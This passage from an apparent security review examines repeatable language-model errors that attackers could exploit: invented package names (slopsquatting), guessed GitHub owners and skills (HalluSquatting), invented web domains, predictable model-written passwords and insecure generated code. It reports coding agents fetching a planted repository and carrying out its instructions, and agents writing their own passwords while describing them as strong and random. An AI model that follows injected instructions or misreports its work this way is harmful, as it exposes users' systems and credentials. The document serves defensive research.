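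Tseng and colleagues tested the transformer at successive stages of its training and found that it became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger. It also lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the same opening until the developers added positions from it to the program's training. The transformer was not trained on those positions. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that misjudging rings is not the only mistake that separately trained Go programs share.

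### How far the lesson extends

The Go researchers had advantages that many attackers lack. Their opponent was a fixed network that they could run privately as often as their computing resources allowed, and every game ended in a clear win or loss that the attacking program could learn from. An attacker who tests a company's live system may attract attention and may not be able to tell whether an attempt has worked. The system may also change before the attacker has learned much. An attacker who rents a language model can study it in private, but can clearly measure success only for some errors, such as an invented package name, which anyone can look up in a registry.

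KataGo's error also does little harm unless an opponent deliberately creates a ring. The language model errors in the next three sections appear in answers to ordinary requests, so an attacker doesn't have to steer the model toward them. The Go results show that a highly skilled system can contain a repeatable error, but not how often such errors occur in normal use.

Tseng and colleagues argue that other AI systems will probably be harder to protect, because Go should have been an easy case. An opponent can make only a limited set of moves, and the programs are far better than humans. This gives good reason to doubt that greater ability alone will make language models secure. It is weaker evidence that language models have similar blind spots, because they learn first from human writing, while the suspected cause in Go is learning almost entirely from their own games.

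## Invented names of packages, repositories and web domains

When a language model writes a program, its installation instructions sometimes include a software package that does not exist. This mistake is called a package hallucination. Anyone can look up a name in a public registry, so researchers have counted how often models invent names, how often they repeat them and how many invented names different models share. One researcher has also checked how many of the names somebody later registered.

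### How an invented name becomes a weakness

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a registry. In 2026, PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, listed about 857,000 packages, and npm, the main one for JavaScript, listed about 4.2 million. Anyone with an email address can upload a new package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Installing a package can run whatever code its author put in it.

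Attackers abused this openness before language models could write useful code. In typosquatting, they register a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and wait for somebody to mistype it. In slopsquatting, they register a package name that a model has invented. If the model recommends that name to many people, the attacker controls what those people install under it, without contacting them or the model's developer.

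An invented package name is nearly harmless until somebody registers it, because the installation fails with an error message. After that, the installation succeeds without warning. Checking that the package exists therefore doesn't catch the mistake once it becomes dangerous. A later section covers better remedies.

An early test suggested that people would install packages whose names AI models had invented. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, asked several models 2,500 programming questions and published a harmless package under one of the names they kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of those downloads may not have involved a model, because people could easily have misread a real tool's name the same way.

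### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the main point of comparison for later work. It tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript. Half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in total.

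The researchers collected package names in three ways. They looked for installation commands in the answers, gave each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and asked which packages would suit the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of 10 January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million package names the researchers collected, 19.7% were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, and the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Only 7% of the output contained an installation command, so most of the names appeared because the researchers asked for them. The percentages therefore do not show how often a model tells someone, unprompted, to install a package that doesn't exist, though a user whose program fails to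 run might well ask for package names too.

To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python requests that had already led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. They did this with four models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. Their plain-language article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), rounds the first figure to 45% and says about 60% came back at least once, which is one reason slightly different numbers circulate.

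The 43% figure applies to names that had already appeared once, not to all the names a model can invent. Persistent names are overrepresented in that sample because they are much more likely to appear in any given run. Suppose a model always invents the same name for one request, and 100 other requests each have a 1% chance of producing their own invented name. One pass through all 101 requests will produce two invented names on average, one of each kind. About half of the names collected will then be ones that appear every time, although only one of the 101 possible names does. This hardly matters to an attacker, because the repeatable names are the ones worth registering and are also the easiest to find.

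The test also repeated each request word for word. Real users phrase their requests differently, and the experiment does not show how often the same name recurs when the wording changes.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the invented names are not random slips. Restricting the models to their most likely tokens slightly raised the rate of invention. If the names came from unlucky draws of improbable tokens, this restriction should have removed many of them. However, raising the temperature above 1 greatly increased the rate. At the highest temperature the OpenAI service allowed, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the packages it named.

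An attacker would usually have to query the model to learn which names it invents, because guessing misspellings of real packages would miss most of them. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away. Real JavaScript packages that a model had recommended for Python made up 8.7%, and only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had once listed and since removed.

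Different models mostly invented different names. Of the distinct Python names they invented, 81% came from only one of the 16 models. This surprised the researchers, who had expected models with similar training data to share more mistakes, and whose sample included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models. On this evidence, an attacker would have to study each model separately.

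### Fewer inventions in 2026, but some that five models share

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models from four developers. He used the same requests as Spracklen's group and collected one response to each, 199,840 in all. In November he looked up every suspicious name in the live registries, using two methods and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model produced it.

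| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of responses with an invented name | Share of responses with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The models rank differently on the two measures, mainly because GPT-5.4-mini so often gave no usable code. It had the highest share of invented packages among those it mentioned, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package.

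These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper. The first three versions reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, with 127 names shared by all five models, 53 of which outsiders could register. Churilov has withdrawn all of those numbers. The earlier method compared names with an outdated list of packages. It also counted many correct imports as inventions, because Python programs often import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, programs import scikit-learn as "sklearn".

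The counting method makes a large difference in other work too. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average invention rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Counting Python's standard library modules as invented packages would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

The new rates are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is now in the same range as the others, whereas open models used to have rates about four times as high as commercial ones. The comparison across years is only approximate because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen's group also asked the models directly which packages they needed. The 2024 requests have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would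 make their rates misleadingly low.

The improvement doesn't extend to every model in use. In the study of inference-time defenses, a small Qwen model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Churilov tested only leading developers' models and did not test agents, which can search the web or notice that an installation has failed.

All five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. They also did so more often for model-written requests than for real questions from Stack Overflow. Pooled across the models, the rates were 4.8% to 5.4% for model-written requests and 2.3% to 3.1% for Stack Overflow questions, so the overall rates depend partly on the mix of requests.

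#### How much the models' lists overlap

Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names. All five produced 104 of these, and another 128 came from exactly four models. Churilov compared each pair of models using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names they shared divided by the number of different names they invented between them. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists, and it averaged 0.219. If two models invent equally many names, this average means that about 36% of each model's names also appear on the other's list.

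Sharing a developer did not increase the overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, scored 0.176, almost the lowest of the ten pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from companies in different countries, scored highest, at 0.342. The study included only one same-developer pair, so this can't establish a general rule, but it is consistent with the 2024 finding that models in the same family often invent different names.

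The 104 shared names make up under 5% of the distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented names in the experiment. The five models mentioned them 2,699 times, so on average each model produced each name about five times in its roughly 40,000 responses. Each model received every request only once, so most of this repetition must have come from different requests. Spracklen's experiment could not show that because it repeated identical requests.

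Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models would invent the same name. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, and AI companies all train on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by one character. If either explanation is right, one company could train the mistake out of its own model, but other companies' models would still make it.

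Attackers cannot register some of the shared names. Four of the 16 npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organization, so no outsider can use them. The security company Socket judged that the other 12 could be registered. PyPI also blocks some names, and Churilov has not estimated how many of the 88 PyPI names remain available.

Finding the names across all the models tested cost about $1,160 in fees to their providers, and an attacker interested in a single model would pay less.

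### Are newer models' inventions mostly one-offs?

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that newer models make isolated mistakes and no longer tend to invent the same package as one another. The researchers started from real conversations between users and ChatGPT, most of them with GPT-3.5. The code in those conversations used 1,984 different Python modules, of which 285 were invented. Of the invented names, 210 appeared only once and none appeared 50 times or more. The researchers then gave some of the same requests to five newer models, which invented 21 JavaScript packages, each appearing once.

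The paper reports 47 distinct invented Python names for the newer models but says that 132 of them appeared only once, which is impossible. The JavaScript result is consistent. Most invented names already appeared only once with the older model, so the same pattern in the newer models is not clearly a change.

Sample size probably explains most of the disagreement with Churilov. The names that all five of his models shared came up about once per 8,000 requests in each model. In a much smaller sample, such a name would usually appear once or not at all, so it would look like a one-off. The newer models in *WildCode Revisited* also received only requests that had earlier led to insecure code, and these may not be the requests most likely to produce invented packages.

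Both findings can be true, because most of the names a model invents are rare and of little use to an attacker, while a small number come up repeatedly across requests and models. *WildCode Revisited* uses requests from real users, so it may better reflect what an ordinary person encounters. Churilov's larger experiment is more informative about what a patient attacker could find.

### Do people register the names?

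An accident let Churilov test whether attackers use published lists. In April 2026 he sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day he mistakenly uploaded it to a public site, where it stayed until November. He had never published the other invented names, so he could compare the two groups. He committed to his definitions and main test in writing before checking which names anyone had registered.

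In about six months, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or 1.1% of all 2,282. For the main test, Churilov compared published names with similar unpublished names that exactly four models had invented. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had an owner by November, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

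This is weak evidence that publication is safe. If publication had raised the registered share from 1% to about 10.5%, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would probably have missed a rise to 3%. Apparently, few people saw the list either. People downloaded the archive containing it 20 times, and one person made a public copy.

The 1.1% figure does not show how many of the registrations came from people who had consulted a model. Thousands of developers choose names for new packages every day, and some will choose a plausible name that a model has also invented. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had produced. He did not inspect the contents of 22 of the registered packages. Of the other three, one was empty, one was an openly declared name reservation, and one had contained malware, which npm removed.

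At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. npm now holds its 13 names itself, so a new attacker can't simply register them. But models can still recommend a package after its removal, and a developer who followed the same advice before then could have installed malware.

It is unclear whether those attackers found the names by asking a model. Many invented names are close to popular ones, so an ordinary typosquatter could have chosen them without a model's help. The distinction matters for estimating how common slopsquatting is, but the victim installs the malware either way.

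### One invention copied into 237 repositories

In the clearest documented case, an invented package name spread mainly by being copied rather than by models inventing it repeatedly. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, claimed an npm name that had never belonged to a package. By then it appeared in 237 repositories (folders of code and documents) on GitHub. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced every appearance to one upload in October 2025.

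The upload contained 47 skills, which are files of instructions an agent follows to do a kind of task. A language model had written them, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. At least two included an instruction to run a package whose name blended the names of two real tools. About 100 of the later repositories were direct copies of the original. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

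Eriksen's package contained nothing harmful. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated systems copy and scan every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually stop, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the copied instructions. That is likely, though download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Judging by these figures, most of the 30,000 downloads of Lanyado's test package probably didn't come from routine scanning.

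The numbers were small, none of the repositories was major, and nobody was harmed. But the case shows that an error can also recur through copying. A model may have invented the name only once, and people then copied it into other files. Correcting the model would not remove the name from those files, just as it would not fix flawed code the model had already written, and a different model that read the files could run the same command. The evidence that a model invented the name is indirect but good, because the name first appeared in generated files and looks like a typical blend.

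Models are also poor at rejecting a false name that someone else supplies. In a test in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asked for help with an npm package that did not exist. Sixteen of 17 models answered as if it existed. One gave an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. The model with the lowest overall rate of such mistakes also accepted another nonexistent package, which it attributed to Microsoft. These errors differ from those Churilov counted because the user supplied the name, but they mean that when a false name is in circulation, the next model that reads it will rarely question it.

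### Agents that fetch invented repositories and skills

An agent can make this kind of mistake more serious because it may download and run something before anyone reads the name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fetch repositories from GitHub. Each GitHub address includes the owner's name as well as the project's, but users usually mention only the project, so the agent has to find or guess the owner. An attacker can take an address that agents are likely to guess and place instructions there for any agent that fetches it. The paper calls this attack "adversarial hallucination squatting", or HalluSquatting.

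They first asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without web search, for the command to copy each of 15 projects. They asked each model 100 times about each project. The average error rate was 0.9% for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% for ten popular projects created in 2025. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner in 100 attempts.

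The difference probably arises because the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. More recent training data would cover some of them, but newer projects will always appear. Individual wrong answers about repositories therefore go out of date and new ones replace them, whereas an invented package name may persist through several generations of models because the confusing text stays on the internet.

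Most of these wrong answers would not have helped an attacker, because they either named an owner who already had a GitHub account or were obvious placeholders. But in 27% of the 6,000 responses about recent projects, anyone could have registered the owner's name.

Models from all three companies gave some of the same wrong addresses. Of the 1,616 different addresses the models gave, 18 were unclaimed and came from at least two models. Spira and colleagues estimate that, for each recent project, one well-chosen address would have matched between 9% and 35% of the wrong answers. Repetition varied widely. For the same project, one model might give the same wrong address more than 90% of the time while another gave dozens of different ones.

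#### What searching changes

Commercial assistants can search the web, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether they did. In 1,381 usable runs with one assistant, Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when it searched first and 0.9% when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs.

Whether a model searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Inside Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 never gave a wrong address in the main test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average error rate of 71.5% on recent projects. Four models from OpenAI and Google had error rates between 1.5% and 8%. But rewording the request raised one Google model's error rate on a single project from 6% to 90%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 100% to 20%. Searching also failed fairly often for a project that shared its name with something else.

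The error rate depended on the assistant as well as the model. Google's assistant, Gemini CLI, searched in only about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. An error rate measured on a model alone can therefore be far too high for one product and roughly right for another.

Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack with fake credentials and a repository of their own. Six coding assistants fetched the repository and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of runs. The researchers had chosen a project whose address the models often got wrong, so these rates do not apply to requests in general. They told the affected companies before publishing.

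#### Skills, and a shared source of error outside the model

They found even more agreement between models when they asked personal assistants to install skills from an online marketplace. For one very popular skill, they made ten attempts with each of four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None of the 40 attempts installed the right skill, and in 38 the assistant asked for the same nonexistent name.

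With one model and 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts led to names that nobody had registered. The researchers selected skills whose names were likely to cause trouble, so this is not an estimate for the whole marketplace. They tested each combination of model and skill only ten times, because a person had to run every attempt by hand.

Spira and colleagues trace the errors largely to the marketplace's own installation guide, which the assistant reads before each installation. Its wording seems to lead different models to the same misreading. A company that switched to another developer's model would therefore have kept the error, whereas the marketplace might remove it for everyone by rewriting the guide or changing how it matches names.

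### Invented web domains

Models invent web addresses too. An attacker who registers one can put up a fake login page or collect data that a program sends there. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, calls this "phantom squatting". To find out how many such domains exist, Unit 42 sent 685,339 requests about 913 well-known brands to two small, inexpensive models from different providers for *Phantom Squatting* (2026). It ran the requests at three temperatures, with output ranging from very predictable to very varied.

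The models produced 2.1 million web addresses. Of these, 13,229 were confirmed as malicious, and about 250,000 of the invented domains had no owner. Unit 42 treats a domain as more dangerous if a model still produces it at a low temperature, or if both models produce it, because more users are then likely to see it. The totals are weak evidence about everyday use because the researchers wrote requests to exploit known weaknesses in the models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise.

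Unit 42 then watched the most worrying domains to see whether anyone would register them. In the cases it reports, its system flagged the domain 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered it. One attacker, who had used an AI coding assistant to build a set of fake login pages, registered a domain 23 days after Unit 42 predicted it. Both models came out before the malicious domains existed, so they could not have learned those names from reports of the attacks.

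Defenders can evidently find some dangerous names before attackers do. Churilov's results for packages support this, since registrations of the unpublished names came a median of 89 days after his observation period began. A company could use a delay like that to register a domain itself or block it. Once an attacker has the domain, defenders have much less time. Unit 42 saw some domains go from registration to active attack within hours, and filters that rely on a site's reputation have no record of a new one.

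It is less clear that the attackers got their domains from a model. There are about 270 unregistered domains per brand alone, and many would be obvious choices for an ordinary phishing site, such as a brand's name combined with a word for a service. With that many predictions, some would match an attacker's choice even if the attacker had never asked a model. Unit 42 also sells products that block such domains, which gives it an interest in the threat. The 23-day case shows that a model's inventions can predict an attacker's choice, but a criminal looking for a convincing bank address may have come up with the same one independently.

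## Passwords written by language models

A predictable password takes less work to exploit than an invented package name, because an attacker who guesses the password can log in without having to register a package and wait for somebody to install it. People ask chat assistants for passwords, and coding agents write passwords into the software they set up, sometimes without the user noticing. The main study of how predictable these passwords are is *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular.

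### Fifty requests to three models

Irregular sent each model the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, always in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The temperature was 0.7, a common setting.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote only 30 different passwords in its 50 runs. One of them came up 18 times and three others came up twice each. Each password had 14 to 16 characters and mixed letters, digits and symbols, so any one of them looked random, but together they showed clear patterns. More than half began with the same capital letter, six characters appeared in every password, and most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice. A random password of 16 characters, drawn from a set of 70, has about a 16% chance of containing no repeated characters, so 50 such passwords in a row could not plausibly happen by chance.

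The other two models rarely repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed patterns too. GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords per response, and 49 different ones appeared first. Nearly all of these began with the same letter, and almost half of those had the same second character. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 50 different passwords, 41 of which began with the same letter in upper or lower case.

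### Measuring predictability in bits

A generator that chooses each character uniformly from 70 gives log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits of entropy, per character. Sixteen such characters give about 98 bits. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the entropy is lower, and Shannon's formula gives its value:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome. Of Claude's 50 passwords, 52% began with the same character, 18% with a second, 14% with a third, and 4% with each of four others. These shares contribute 0.49, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.74 bits, with the last figure being the total for the four rarest characters. The sum is 2.08 bits, about the same as a uniform choice among four characters.

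Irregular repeated this sum for every position and added the results, which gave about 27 bits for a whole password. Even that is probably too high. Adding the positions separately treats each character as an independent choice, but the earlier characters often reveal the later ones. The correct sum uses the entropy of each character given those before it, which can't be larger on average:

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}) \le \sum_i H(X_i)$$

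Suppose a model always writes one of two 16-character passwords, with equal probability, and the two differ at every position. The password has one bit of entropy, because its first character determines the rest. Calculating the entropy of each position separately and adding the results would give 16 bits, because each position has one bit on its own.

Treating each whole password as a single outcome avoids this problem. It gives about 4 bits for Claude's 50 runs, but that is probably too low, because an estimate from 50 runs can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. The true value is probably between 4 and 27 bits, and a sample this small can't narrow that range much further.

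Irregular could estimate the entropy of a GPT-5.2 password from the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI's service reports them for the five most likely tokens at each step. In these passwords a token was basically one character. The researchers calculated the entropy of each character in one 20-character password given the characters before it, which avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. The first character had 2.19 bits and most of the others had less than one. The model gave the 15th character a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length. This estimate comes from a single response, and a password that began differently might have been more or less predictable.

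Entropy also understates the risk from Claude's most common password, because it averages over all the passwords a model might write, while an attacker can start with the most likely one. A password with a 36% share carries only −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. If a model wrote one fixed password 36% of the time and otherwise drew a perfectly random 98-bit password, its entropy would still be high, at about 64 bits, but a single guess would open more than a third of the accounts. The 36% figure is uncertain, since 18 out of 50 is compatible with a true share of about 24% to 50%.

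### Why the passwords looked strong

Password strength meters rated Claude's output highly. KeePass, a popular password manager, put one of the passwords at around 100 bits of entropy, and the strength estimator zxcvbn calculated that cracking it would take "centuries". Such tools look for dictionary words, common formats and other signs of a human choice, and these passwords contain none. But a password's entropy depends on how it was generated. A 16-character string that would be excellent if it came from a secure random generator is a terrible password if a model gives it to a third of the people who ask. A meter can't detect this weakness without data on what the model tends to write.

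Older models have scored worse on other tests. In 2025 Kaspersky used a machine learning test of password strength and judged 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's too weak. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes wrote passwords of fewer than 12 characters, which any password strength meter can detect.

Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.0, the highest value Claude accepts, its most common password still appeared twice in ten runs. At zero, it appeared all ten times. Ten runs are too few to show whether the higher setting helped slightly, but a secure generator would essentially never repeat a password. A small effect is expected when probabilities are as lopsided as GPT-5.2's. For example, a character with a probability of 99.7% at temperature 1 and only one alternative still has about 95% at temperature 2.

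### When agents write passwords themselves

A coding agent can run a secure generator with a one-line command, but it doesn't always do so. Irregular tried several agents and described examples, but didn't count how often each behavior occurred. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes used a secure generator, but in several other runs it wrote the password itself and called it a "strong random password" in its reasoning. Claude Code usually wrote passwords itself when running Opus 4.5 and usually called a generator when running Opus 4.6.

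That improvement depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked Claude Code to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one, it went back to making up its own, and Google's Gemini CLI did the same. In larger tasks, the user may not mention a password at all. Some agents often generated a password properly when asked for a "secure" database server, but could make one up when asked for a server and then for an administrator account. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, also made up a password while registering an account on a website. Schneier, in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), found the weakness unsurprising but considered it a problem because autonomous agents will be creating accounts.

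Reviewers can easily miss such passwords. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 silent failures, in which a coding agent's work contained a security flaw that its tests did not reveal. In ten of them, the agent had written a password, key or similar secret directly into the code. The login code around it was often correct, so testing whether the program worked would not have raised suspicion.

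Agents and models also reuse secrets that don't look random. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company had various models write 20,656 web applications. The models repeatedly used particular passwords and signing keys, which seemed to differ from model to model. One value, an obvious placeholder, came from several models and appeared in 1,182 applications, or almost 6%. Invicti had asked for applications that were ready for real use, and had varied the themes, programming frameworks and temperature, so its study is better evidence than Irregular's that models repeat themselves across different requests. Invicti attributes the reuse to models copying secrets from examples in their training data. A signing key lets an application confirm who has logged in, so an attacker who knows it may be able to pose as an administrator.

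### Other models, and passwords in public code

GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, repeated Irregular's experiment on a larger scale, collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models by 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 again repeated passwords most often, and only 35% of its passwords were unique. The share was between 50% and 60% for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. Unique passwords could still be highly patterned. One Llama model put the same six-character sequence into 96% of its passwords. Models from four providers also shared a four-character sequence, which appeared in an average of 13% of their passwords.

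All the Opus 4.6 passwords in GitGuardian's sample began with a lowercase letter, whereas 30 of Irregular's 50 began with a capital. Different prompts or settings probably explain this. Irregular, for example, used Claude through a service that leaves out the Claude app's hidden instructions. An attacker's list of common passwords collected in one setting may therefore miss many of those generated in another. Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, and there seems to be no published test of their successors.

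Passwords of this kind appear in real code. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of them and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions. GitGuardian trained a simple statistical classifier on its sample and ran it on 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. The classifier labelled 28,000 of them, or about 0.08%, as written by a model, and GitGuardian concluded that the problem was "not widespread". Some of these 28,000 were database passwords or default passwords for new servers.

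That count could be too low or too high. The classifier used strict thresholds, so it may have missed many passwords. But GitGuardian gave no false-positive rate, and a rate of just 0.08% would be enough to produce all 28,000 matches. The clearest evidence that agents wrote some of these passwords is that 41 code changes named Claude as a co-author.

These passwords are useful mainly as a hint of what private code contains, since anyone could already read them on GitHub without having to guess. In October 2026 GitHub added an AI detector that looks for passwords before code is uploaded (Pogorelec, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, 2026). The detector reduces exposure, but a password that stays private can still be predictable.

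### How many guesses an attacker gets

Irregular estimated that an ordinary computer could crack a 27-bit password in seconds. The estimate assumes that the attacker has stolen a site's password database. Sites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. The attacker hashes one guess after another and looks for a match. Irregular assumed a fast hash and stated that its estimate ignored slower hashes and limits on login attempts.

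Both defenses slow an attacker considerably. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, one machine needs about 29 hours to try 2²⁰ passwords and about five months to try 2²⁷. If the attacker must use the site's own login page and gets five attempts an hour, 2²⁰ guesses take 24 years. But neither defense gives much protection to an account that uses the password Claude generates most often, because the attacker may need only one guess.

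The attacker also has to find accounts whose passwords were written by a model. Even on GitHub, GitGuardian attributed only about one password in 4,300 to Anthropic's models, so trying the password Claude generates most often on random accounts would nearly always fail. It would work better against a service if the attacker knows which agent the owner used to build it.

Nobody appears to have documented a break-in that relied on a model's predictable password. The OECD's incident database entry on the Kaspersky test, *AI-Generated Passwords Pose Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), classed it as a potential hazard because there was no report of actual harm. Irregular and GitGuardian don't report any victims either. This is weak reassurance, since someone whose account is broken into may never learn how the attacker got the password.

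### The Debian fault of 2008

Predictable secrets that look strong have caused security problems before. On 13 May 2008, Debian's developers announced that their version of the OpenSSL library had been producing guessable encryption keys. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, which came from an incorrect change Debian had made to the library, according to the advisory reproduced in Launchpad's *Activity log for bug #229964* (2008).

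Software that generates random numbers needs an unpredictable starting value, called a seed. According to Debian's guide to the fault, the altered library took its seed only from the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program. The process ID had 32,767 possible values, so on a given type of computer the library could produce only that many different streams of random numbers. That is 15 bits, less than Irregular's estimate for GPT-5.2. The keys had their usual length and looked normal, and people used them for remote logins, private networks and website certificates. One password manager also used the library, so the passwords it suggested were predictable too.

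Installing a corrected library did not repair the old keys, so owners had to replace every key that the faulty version had made since September 2006. Defenders published lists of the weak keys, along with programs to check for them. Ubuntu's *USN-612-8*, a notice for a system based on Debian, said that some keys were "much more common than they should be". Debian's updated remote-login software rejected listed keys where it could. In August, Ben Laurie reported in an advisory archived by Packet Storm that several providers of a shared login service were still using weak certificates.

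Defenders could publish a similar list of models' most common passwords, and websites could refuse any password on it. This would block Claude's most common one, but it would work less well than Debian's lists did. The 2008 fault had a fixed set of possible outputs that anyone could calculate in full. A model has no such limit, its most common passwords change with the prompt and the version, and a list of whole passwords would miss nearly everything GPT-5.2 generated. Outsiders can also check a server's public key without knowing the secret half, but only a password's owner, or the site when someone sets it, can check it against a list.

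### Leaving the choice to a secure generator

The remedy is to generate passwords with a cryptographically secure random number generator, which password managers have built in. The generator takes its seed from unpredictable data that the operating system collects, and nobody can feasibly predict its next output from its earlier output. An attacker who knows exactly how it works still has to guess a 16-character password with the full 98 bits of entropy.

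An agent has to call a secure random number generator. Programming languages also offer ordinary random functions, and *CIPHER* (2026), a test of models' cryptographic code, classes using them to make keys as a vulnerability. *WildCode Revisited* found 17 cases of weak random number generation in 3,032 conversations whose code used random numbers. That rate is low, although many of those programs probably did not need secure numbers.

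Agents react so strongly to small changes in wording that Irregular recommends technical controls that block or override passwords written by a model, with written instructions only as a supplement. GitGuardian adds that a password in a conversation passes through the model provider's servers and may end up in a log file. An agent can avoid this by writing a program that generates the password without displaying it.

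Irregular's claim that passwords written directly by a model are "fundamentally weak" is slightly too broad. In *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025) used language models to produce passphrases and calculated the entropy of the output to guarantee its strength. A model can evidently help make a password memorable as long as something else ensures that it is unpredictable, but someone who simply asks a chatbot for a password doesn't get that guarantee.

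Developers could fix this quickly, since they only need to train models to call a password generator. The passwords that models have already written will stay in use until somebody replaces them, so Irregular advises security teams to look for them and change them. Experience with leaked credentials suggests that replacement will be slow. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that half of the exposed credentials that still worked in July 2026 had been public for more than two years.

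## Recurring security flaws in generated web applications

An attacker can reuse a password or an invented package name exactly as the model wrote it. Most security flaws in generated programs are harder to reuse because they are mistakes in how a program handles input, checks permissions or stores data, and the code around them differs from one program to the next. Researchers have measured for years how often models make such mistakes. More recently, they have studied whether a model repeats the same ones often enough for an outsider to predict them, and most of the evidence on this comes from one study.

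### How often models write insecure code

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's coding assistant Copilot 89 tasks based on the most dangerous known types of software weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) tested five newer models in a similar way and found bugs in almost half of the code. Both studies chose tasks likely to produce insecure code, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary requests.

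The rate looks lower in public code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable flaw. Python files had the highest rates. Most programs consist of many files, so the share of flawed programs is probably higher.

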